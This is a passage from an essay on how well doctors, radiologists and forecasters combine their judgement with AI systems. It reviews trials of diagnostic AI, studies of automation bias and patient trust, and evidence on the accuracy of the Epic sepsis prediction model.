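Here "own odds" are the odds of disease after the radiologist has read the image, and *L* is the factor by which the program's output should multiply those odds. An ideal reasoner sets *b* and *d* to 1 and works out *L* given what she has already seen. The radiologists instead gave the program's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the program's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

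A program's score is more useful when it draws on evidence the person has not already considered. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The program's score would triple the odds for someone who had not seen the image. But the score mostly reflects the same shadow, so it should raise her odds by only a fifth, to 4.8 to 1, or about 83%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice and reaches 12 to 1, or about 92%. Double counting can make a decision worse than it would have been without the program, while giving the score too little weight only wastes some of the program's help.

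Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the program, but not both, unless training can correct these mistakes.

### Doctors with a language model

In trials of doctors using language models, the model alone has tended to score higher than doctors with the model, and both have tended to score higher than doctors without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early example, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some used GPT-4, now a very old model, alongside their usual resources, while the others used only their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a later trial by Goh's group answered questions about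 how they would manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

The doctors may not have known how to use a chatbot. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a more structured approach with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed the case independently, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The gap between the clinicians with AI and the AI alone could be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, but it also gives no sign that they improved them.

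For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered unaided, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The reported counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

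| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

All these figures come from written cases or exam-style questions. Someone had already talked to the patient, examined her and chosen which facts to write down, so the model's score depended partly on human work that the comparison leaves out. A doctor in a clinic does that work herself, so she might add more to the system than these trials suggest. But CORA ran on a fairly modest model in the physicians' study. Running on GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly, and a stronger system leaves the doctor fewer errors to catch.

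### A trial that followed the patients

Accuracy on test cases may not lead to better care. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the effects of such systems on patients as still uncertain. The evidence is better in breast screening because of Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026.

Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI program that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious findings on the images.

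The main measure was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They include tumours that radiologists missed, so the rate is a better indication of how patients fare than a score on test images, although it does not count deaths. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was no worse than screening without it, and the result met that standard.

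Earlier analyses of the trial found clearer benefits. The ASCO Post reports that radiologists' workload fell by 44% and that they detected 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives.

MASAI is good evidence for using AI in screening, but it does not show whether a radiologist improves on the program, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the program alone. It compared reading by two radiologists with reading that usually involved one radiologist and the program. Most of the reduction in work came from using the program's scores to decide which images needed a second reader, so images with low scores received less human attention. The German screening programme did not allow this.

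### Forecasting

Forecasts can be checked against what later happens, so a study of forecasting doesn't need to find another correct answer to compare people with. Csaszar and colleagues used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the website Kickstarter. They asked 346 managers, three investors with MBA training and a range of language models which projects would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Combining human and AI forecasts did not improve on the best model.

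Thirty projects is a small sample, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which model would be best. The combinations also pooled separate forecasts, so they did not test a manager who had learned over months where a particular model goes wrong.

Since then, AI has caught up with much stronger human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. On 5 September, an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

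The Cup did not compare people using AI with AI alone, so its results do not show that AI alone judges better than a person using it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The humans in third and fourth place may well have used AI too. The writer regards the recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

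People may still have more to add on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if somebody takes a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems had done significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier, and the specialists it quotes thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Decisions often depend on these questions. For example, a patient considering a biopsy wants to know what is likely to happen if she has it and if she waits.

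### Following the system at the wrong times

The standard explanation for poor results is *automation bias*, the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), this happens because people have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

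Automation bias does harm in some settings. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer after seeing the AI's advice. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct answer 38 times, so the changes made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

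In other settings, people rarely adopt an AI system's harmful errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists did so in only 12 of 5,264 observations. The rate was low partly because the program was wrong only 120 times. The pathologists adopted a harmful error in about one in ten of those cases. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate might overestimate how well its staff catch errors.

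People also make the opposite mistake. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it still does better than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in 2015, and Agarwal and colleagues note that their radiologists' neglect of the program resembles it. The same user can have both tendencies, accepting some bad suggestions and rejecting some good ones. Urging her to trust the system more would lead her to reject fewer good suggestions but accept more bad ones.

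A person using an AI system needs to recognise the cases in which she knows better than the system. In 219 of the decisions in the dermatology study, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them, or 78%, and the physician in 48. Physicians who always followed CORA would therefore have chosen the right answer in 78% of these cases, but the physicians actually chose it in 64%. They were about equally good at accepting CORA's correct answers and resisting its wrong ones, which was not enough because CORA was right much more often. If they had always chosen correctly between the two answers, their accuracy across all decisions would have been 94%, compared with CORA's 87.5%.

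One possible remedy is to show users the basis for each output. CORA's citations were informative, since its answers were right about 93% of the time when the physicians judged that a source supported them, and about 66% of the time otherwise. But the citations also made wrong answers more persuasive. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. The broader evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people improved more over working alone when the AI provided explanations. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

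### When the human half gets worse

A doctor can also lose the skill that made her worth including. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study that worried Hanhart and Zohar, examined more than 1,400 colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after several months of regular use.

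The adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger than six points. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

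The study by Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI, so the cause of the fall remains uncertain. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found without the software. When a doctor and the software work together, the more important figure is how many growths the doctor finds that the software misses. A doctor who looks less carefully in general would presumably find fewer of those too, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure this.

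### What is left of the hybrid view

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine make their claim only for people who have successfully appropriated a system. A defender of this hybrid view can fairly say that these experiments rarely included such people and are therefore a limited test of it. Agarwal's radiologists had instructions, a video and fifty example cases, and the dermatologists had 16 questions. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did.

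This reply is legitimate only if we can identify successful appropriation by something other than its results. Otherwise, every pair that does worse than the system could be called a failed appropriation, and no evidence could count against the view. A defender should therefore say in advance which users qualify, which might be those who have worked with one version of a system for a year, have learned the outcomes of their cases, and uphold its correct flags much more often than its false ones. One could then compare these users with the system alone on new cases. None of the experiments here made that comparison, so the claim that appropriation produces a superior knower is still largely untested.

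There is evidence that a person can add to an AI system's accuracy. People and the AI did better together on the bird pictures, and the dermatologists would have reached 94% with perfect choices. The radiologists' estimates also contained information that improved on the program's, but a statistical formula used that information well while the radiologists themselves did not. This is consistent with Meehl's argument that formulas usually combine information better than clinicians do. It may be most accurate for the doctor to report what she sees and for a formula to combine her report with the program's. Nobody in that arrangement uses the system critically, so it is hard to call it a hybrid agent in the sense Ferrario and colleagues intend.

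Dividing the cases between a program and a radiologist raises a similar difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a hospital send some images to the program and others to the radiologist. The results may be better than either could achieve alone, but the improvement would come from how the hospital allocates the cases, and the radiologist might never see the program's output. A patient would then have more reason to trust the hospital that designed the arrangement than any pairing of radiologist and program within it.

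Better systems also make appropriation harder. To improve on CORA, a physician had to pick the right side in more than 78% of the disagreements. If a new version made half as many errors, the physician would have to be even more selective and would have fewer errors to learn from. At some point the defender may have to concede that, on a narrow question such as whether a spot is cancer, the system alone is the better source. The defender could then no longer argue that anyone is obliged to believe the pair because it is more accurate. The doctor could still explain the result, find out what the patient wants and answer for the decision to rely on the system, but these are reasons for thick trust in the doctor and do not make the pair's verdict more likely to be true.

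A hospital can find out whether it has reached that point by recording the radiologist's first reading, the program's output and the final verdict for each woman, then comparing all three with the results of biopsies and later screening. If the final verdicts are less accurate than the program's, the hospital should change how its radiologists use the program or stop letting them overrule it on that question.

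## Where people direct their trust in practice

Patients seldom see such a comparison, and it might not change whom they trust. Most of those surveyed at the breast clinic preferred a radiologist even if AI proved more accurate. But asking someone generally whether they trust AI cannot show whether they distinguish the machine from the person using it, so a few studies have asked people to rate each possible trustee separately.

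### When AI corrects an adviser

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 online participants to play a student planning next year's courses with a human adviser. The participants could not check the advice themselves, much like a patient who cannot read a mammogram.

Each participant went through one of six versions of a simulated chat. In three, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course choice. Depending on the version, she then found the mistake by checking a rule book, called on an AI assistant that found it, or was alerted to it by an AI assistant that monitored the chat automatically. The other three versions had the same arrangements but no mistake. All six ended with a valid schedule.

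All participants then rated the adviser. The 109 whose version included AI also rated the assistant and the "advisor-AI team" on the same three statements. The table shows the share of the variation in these 109 people's ratings that was associated with whether the adviser had made a mistake.

| Statement | Adviser | Adviser and AI as a team | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 8% | 4% | No significant effect |
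| I have a good feeling when relying on it | 11% | 3% (could be chance) | No significant effect |
| I can trust its information | 11% | 6% | No significant effect |

On a separate scale from 1 to 100, participants rated an adviser working without AI at about 85 if she made no mistake and 64 if she did. They rated an adviser who could call on an AI assistant at 83 and 67, respectively. So most of the loss of trust fell on the adviser, even though her mistake did the student no harm, and the assistant gained no measurable trust by catching it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows both that the process can recover from an error and that the adviser needed correcting.

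The researchers inferred from trust ratings that people kept holding the human responsible, but they never asked participants whom they blamed or credited. The AI was also right every time, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted it less after a mistake of its own. The finding that the AI earned no credit rests on a statistically non-significant result among 109 people. Further analyses suggested that it made no difference whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in automatically, but they did not test whether catching a mistake raised trust in the AI. Participants may simply have expected software to know the course rules.

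Participants had reason to lose some trust in the adviser, because a mistake is evidence about competence. But they also rated her lower for integrity and benevolence, with effects of about 6% and 4%. Overlooking a course rule is hardly evidence of dishonesty or ill will, so these ratings look more like blame, which belongs with thick trust.

The results give some reason to doubt that people will readily trust a hybrid agent. The adviser and the AI together always reached the right answer, yet two of the three ratings of the team fell after a mistake. Participants also did not reward an adviser for choosing to check her work with the AI, although this is roughly what competent use requires. Their willingness to use her again, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 1.2 points lower after a mistake if she had chosen to check, and 0.6 points lower if the AI had stepped in automatically. That difference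 could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects of how the AI was involved.

### A doctor, a chatbot or both

The questions about adviser, AI and team came from an earlier study of patients' preferences. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 adults in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine seeking help for an unexplained illness. Each participant read twelve short descriptions of dealing with a doctor, a doctor supported by an AI system, or a chatbot alone, in four branches of medicine.

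Participants trusted the doctor most, the doctor with AI next and the chatbot least. Which of the three the patient dealt with had a large effect, accounting for about 44% of the variation that remained after the analysis set aside other sources. This figure is not comparable with those in the table above because each participant judged all three options, which removes differences in how trusting people generally are. The same order held for satisfaction and willingness to follow the treatment. People reacted to a doctor with AI very differently in psychiatry than in cardiology, orthopaedics and dermatology.

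The descriptions varied only in the branch of medicine, whom the patient dealt with, and small details of wording. Participants therefore had no evidence that the doctor was more accurate than the chatbot, and must have relied on what they already believed about each. Those beliefs may have been sensible in 2022, when the study took place, and may have changed since.

In other research, most patients preferred doctors who used AI to either doctors or AI alone. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found this in nine studies. In one of them, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 62% of 12,652 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The share was 80% among people who called themselves experts on AI and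 46% among those who said they knew nothing about it.

Part of the disagreement may come from wording. Riedl and colleagues asked about a "physician who is supported by the chatbot", which sounds less impressive than AI-assisted screening. Cancer patients may also know that software can help read scans. A preference for a doctor working with AI does not show that patients hold the hybrid view, since they may just want a doctor to monitor the system.

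The most direct test of whether trust follows accuracy is to make people choose between a more accurate AI system and a less accurate human. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* reports that surgical patients preferred a doctor with poorer information to an AI system with better information. But the paper's text and figure caption label the two options in opposite ways, so the result needs confirming.

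### Distrusting people and choosing machines

The usual preference for humans might weaken or reverse among people who distrust them. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) suggest that people who find other humans biased or unreliable rely instead on AI, which seems more neutral or competent. They call this *deferred trust*.

Researchers gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, such as wanting to know when someone invented the light bulb or wanting revenge on somebody. For each situation, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. They chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. In a group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time, but in social and moral situations they mostly chose people. The students chose AI more often than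 peers overall, even though they had earlier given it a lower average trust rating, so a person's choice of guide does not necessarily show whom they trust most.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then used machine learning to predict who would choose AI in three situations where it was popular. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. The predictions were weak, with AUCs of 0.54, 0.61 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' average precision was 0.86 or more, but a high score on that measure is easy to get when most people choose the same option.

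The paper's title claims more than this correlation can support. Students who use AI a lot may have come to think less of human advice, or some third factor may explain both. The task also produces part of the result. Students had to pick one of five guides, so those who distrusted the three human ones had only two left, and they may have picked AI as the least bad option without trusting it any more than other students do.

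Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, looked for a connection between trust in automation and a readiness to treat AI as an authority. They surveyed 610 people in Italy between 2022 and 2024, starting with computer science students and spreading the survey through their contacts. More than 60% of respondents were under 26.

Milella and Cabitza found that people who trusted automation more were somewhat more willing to see AI replace human experts (a correlation of 0.26) and tended to expect fewer errors from it (0.22). They were also slightly more willing to have AI judge a criminal case (0.18) and to take a navigation system's route over a friend's (0.16). The strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 7% of the variation. Milella and Cabitza accept that such differences are probably too small to matter in practice and do not establish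 causes. When they compared people with high and low trust in automation, the difference in willingness to replace experts could have been due to chance.

Their survey suggests that a person's general attitude to automation poorly predicts when they will defer to a machine. It also offers slight evidence about trust in the human and the system together, since respondents who wanted a human and an AI system to judge a criminal case jointly trusted automation a little more than those who wanted only a human.

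### Reasons on display

People may be responding to how a particular system looks, since general attitudes explain so little. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, asked more than 450 people in over 30 countries to choose between pairs of fictional AI products, which had no track record, and explain which they would trust. Inie drew four lines of reasoning, including one called "human favoritism", from almost 3,000 written answers. Participants saw either a more technical description of each product or one in the style of an excited news story, and the wording affected some people's evaluations.

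Many language models now give users a more persuasive cue by generating intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps tend to make the answer more accurate. Users may see the steps themselves, a smaller model's summary of them, or just a label such as "analysing". The steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displaying reasoning steps can make an AI system look like a superior mind. The steps resemble a person working through a problem, so users come to think the system reasons. They defer to it when they also believe it is more competent than they are, since the ability to reason does not by itself qualify someone to calculate a drug dose. Machines' long-standing reputation for precision and objectivity encourages the belief that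 the system is more competent. Users may then infer from good performance on one task that the system is good at others too. Someone who has seen a program detect pneumonia might wrongly trust it to detect a rarer lung disease.

The paper argues for this account but does not test it with data of its own. Lack and colleagues also say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. They draw on other people's experiments, many of them about different kinds of explanation. In some, explanations led clinicians to give more weight to a program's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. In one set of experiments on skin conditions, explanations led laypeople to follow the AI too readily, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

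Lack and colleagues' claim that deference requires a human-like appearance seems too strong, because they also point out that people regularly let a calculator do their arithmetic, and nobody imagines that a calculator is thinking. A human-like display might still matter for tasks that seem to need judgement. Researchers could test this by giving people the same answers, some of them wrong, with and without the displayed steps, and checking whether the steps lead people to accept more of the wrong ones.

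Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons, which seems premature. Like CORA's citations, displayed reasoning could help users judge an answer, but it could also make wrong answers more persuasive. If it does both, the better policy depends on which effect is larger and on who is reading.

### Trust as a contest

People may also trust a human expert less when a machine seems better. Malone, Afroogh and colleagues (2024), in *When Trust is Zero Sum*, describe trust as a rivalrous good, meaning that more trust in one party leaves less for others. If a doctor recommends one treatment and a program recommends another, the patient can follow only one, and the doctor may lose standing even if her advice was good.

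This can happen without anybody losing a job. A hospital might keep its radiologists but forbid them to act until they have consulted a program or agree with it. Malone and colleagues call this an epistemic harm, a term they take from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, because it fails to recognise that a qualified person can judge for herself. Prejudice could make the harm unjust. Since patients tend to rate female doctors less favourably than male ones, they might trust a program more than a woman but less than an equally good man, and the program would then displace women first.

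Malone and colleagues concede that sources do not always compete for trust, since people can trust several advisers or combine conflicting advice into one plan. Trusting a source is also different from choosing to follow its advice. A patient given two incompatible recommendations can follow only one but still think highly of both sources. The course-planning experiment fits this distinction, because trust in the adviser fell without a matching rise in trust in the AI. But the experiment did not properly test competition between the two, since participants never had to choose between them.

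An expert's entitlement to trust also depends on how good her judgement is. If a program is better than a radiologist at finding a kind of tumour, a patient who follows the program doesn't wrong the radiologist. Malone and colleagues accept something close to this, saying that accuracy and the patient's own choice matter most in deciding whether a tumour is cancerous. They think the expert's standing should count for more when she knows things the program doesn't, or when little is at stake, as when a radio DJ picks a slightly worse playlist than a program would.

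Their remedy is *adversarial collaboration*, in which the program criticises the expert's verdict instead of giving its own. It looks for counterevidence, offers other explanations or makes the best case for the opposite conclusion. A radiologist who saw no tumour in a mammogram would have to answer the strongest case for one, but would keep his authority over the final decision. His patients might still trust him less. If people trust an adviser less after seeing software correct her, a program designed to find weaknesses in her reasoning could make the problem worse whenever patients see it at work.

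### From whom people trust to whom they should

None of these studies shows that people trusted the wrong party, because none varied how reliable the AI was. The course-planning assistant never made a mistake, and the imaginary patients had no information about anyone's accuracy. To show that trust was misplaced, researchers would have to vary a system's accuracy separately from its presentation, give people a fair chance to learn how accurate it was, and then see whether their trust depended on the accuracy or the presentation. Even then, finding that people trust doctors would not settle whether that trust is justified, or whether a machine can be a proper object of thick trust.

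The findings are more useful for predicting what will happen to people who work with AI. If patients keep holding the radiologist responsible when software has shaped the result, he is more likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

People's reactions may also discourage good practice, because an adviser who loses trust whenever a correction becomes visible has a reason to hide corrections or avoid asking for a check. A hospital could tell patients beforehand how often a second look changes a reading, so that a correction would seem normal. None of these studies tested this, so it is unclear whether patients would judge the radiologist less harshly.

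## One automated prediction under the three views: the sepsis alarm

Hospital staff must decide quickly how far to trust a sepsis alarm, often without the patient knowing that software was involved. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but Karandeep Singh, a doctor who studies these alarms, says that staff often can't be certain a patient has sepsis until after the fact.

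The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the best-known program for predicting sepsis. Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record a weight and adds the results. One input, which later proved important, is whether staff have ordered antibiotics. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alarm threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6.

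Each hospital also decides how the alarm reaches staff and how they respond. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes one arrangement, in which an alert interrupts a nurse's work on the computer and staff then call a "sepsis huddle" about the patient. A doctor who suspects sepsis can order fluids, antibiotics, blood cultures to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, a sign that the body is under strain.

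### What one alarm is worth

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they examined about 38,500 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The model raised an alarm for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the alarms were correct.

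A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient should therefore take an alarm to mean that the patient has about a 12% chance of sepsis during the rest of his stay, up from 7% before the alarm. The alarm multiplies the odds by about 1.9, because the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of the others. A doctor who had put the chance at 1% should raise it to about 2%, and one who had put it at 30% should raise it to about 45%. These increases are too large if the doctor has already considered the pulse, temperature and blood results that the model used. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence and lowers the average patient's chance only from 7% to 5%.

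A 12% chance of sepsis can still be a good reason to examine someone. Singh calculates that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, which might be worthwhile for such a dangerous condition. But doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alarms.

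Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a team that wanted to flag more patients, while a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This is true, but EHRIntelligence quotes researchers who found that higher thresholds missed too many cases and delayed detection. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on it.

According to Singh, Epic had trained the model to predict something else. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed it. Singh says that Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, but doesn't say that its analysis was wrong.

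### Who suspected sepsis first?

If the model learned from clinicians' actions, its score might partly reflect their suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They measured the model's performance using scores from the whole stay, then only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before staff had ordered any of the usual tests or treatments.

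| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The last figure in the table is just as poor, because 5% of all patients had sepsis anyway. An alarm that came before anyone had acted on a suspicion of sepsis gave a doctor no reason to change her mind.

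Part of the decline happened because records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, as expected if it relied on those orders. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic answered that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients.

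This double counting is worse than the radiologists' with the chest X-ray program, because they and the program had looked at the X-ray separately. With the first sepsis model, a worried doctor could order a blood culture or antibiotics, see the score rise partly because of her order, and take the alarm as confirmation that she was right to worry.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also replaced the old training target with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of organ damage in a patient with a suspected infection.

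The updated model clearly performs better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had adopted the update. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

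These figures may make the model look somewhat better than it is. The alarms were live, so they could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis under Sepsis-3. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

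A trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, avoided the first problem by hiding the scores from staff. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits. The AUC did not fall when they excluded scores generated after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after a lactate test. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alarms were correct.

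The new version's alarms were more informative than the old version's, even though a similar share were correct (11%, compared with 12%). Only 2.9% of these patients had sepsis, compared with 7% in the 2021 study, so an alarm multiplied the odds of sepsis by more than four instead of about two. A doctor can use the share of correct alarms to judge how likely an average patient with an alarm is to have sepsis, but that share is a poor way to compare two systems used on different groups of people.

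The new version discriminates better, but most of its alarms are still false. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without local training at three other hospitals near Boston. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% had sepsis. Only about 4% of its high scores were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts, but this can let an early false alarm suppress a later true one. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting repeated alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53.

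It is also unclear how often the new alarms come early enough to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the typical alarm came 3.4 hours before that point. Clinicians may be quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward, so the comparison is only suggestive.

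Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations were using the new version of the sepsis model in August 2025 and more than 100 still had the old one. A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found an average AUC of 0.65 for the model, though Epic pointed out that most of the studies were of its first-generation models.

### Trusting the alarm

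The studies of the alarm do not discuss whom to trust, so applying the three views to it requires inference. Suppose the alarm sounds for a man recovering from a hip operation. The doctor examines him, decides that his fast pulse is due to pain, and does not give antibiotics. By the next morning the patient is dangerously ill with sepsis.

Someone who trusts the alarm itself would have wanted to see its record before the hospital switched it on. Under computational reliabilism, which justifies relying on an opaque system by testing it, that record would need to include results from this hospital, with this version and threshold, and from before staff had acted. The old version failed such a test at Michigan, but the new one did fairly well at Mass General Brigham.

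If 11% of alarms are correct, the doctor can accept everything the alarm indicates and still think that the man probably does not have sepsis. The alarm conflicts with her judgment only if she had considered sepsis almost impossible. If she had put the chance at 2%, an alarm from the new version would raise it to about 8%, assuming her evidence was independent of the model's. That might justify a lactate test and another visit within the hour, but it is a weak case for antibiotics.

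So this view would support a rule against dismissing an alarm without seeing the patient, but not a rule that every alarm must lead to treatment, since nearly eight people without sepsis would receive antibiotics for each person with it. A doctor who suspects sepsis should also not be reassured when no alarm sounds. At the same threshold, if she thought the chance was 50%, she should still put it at about 18% without an alarm, which is high enough to act on.

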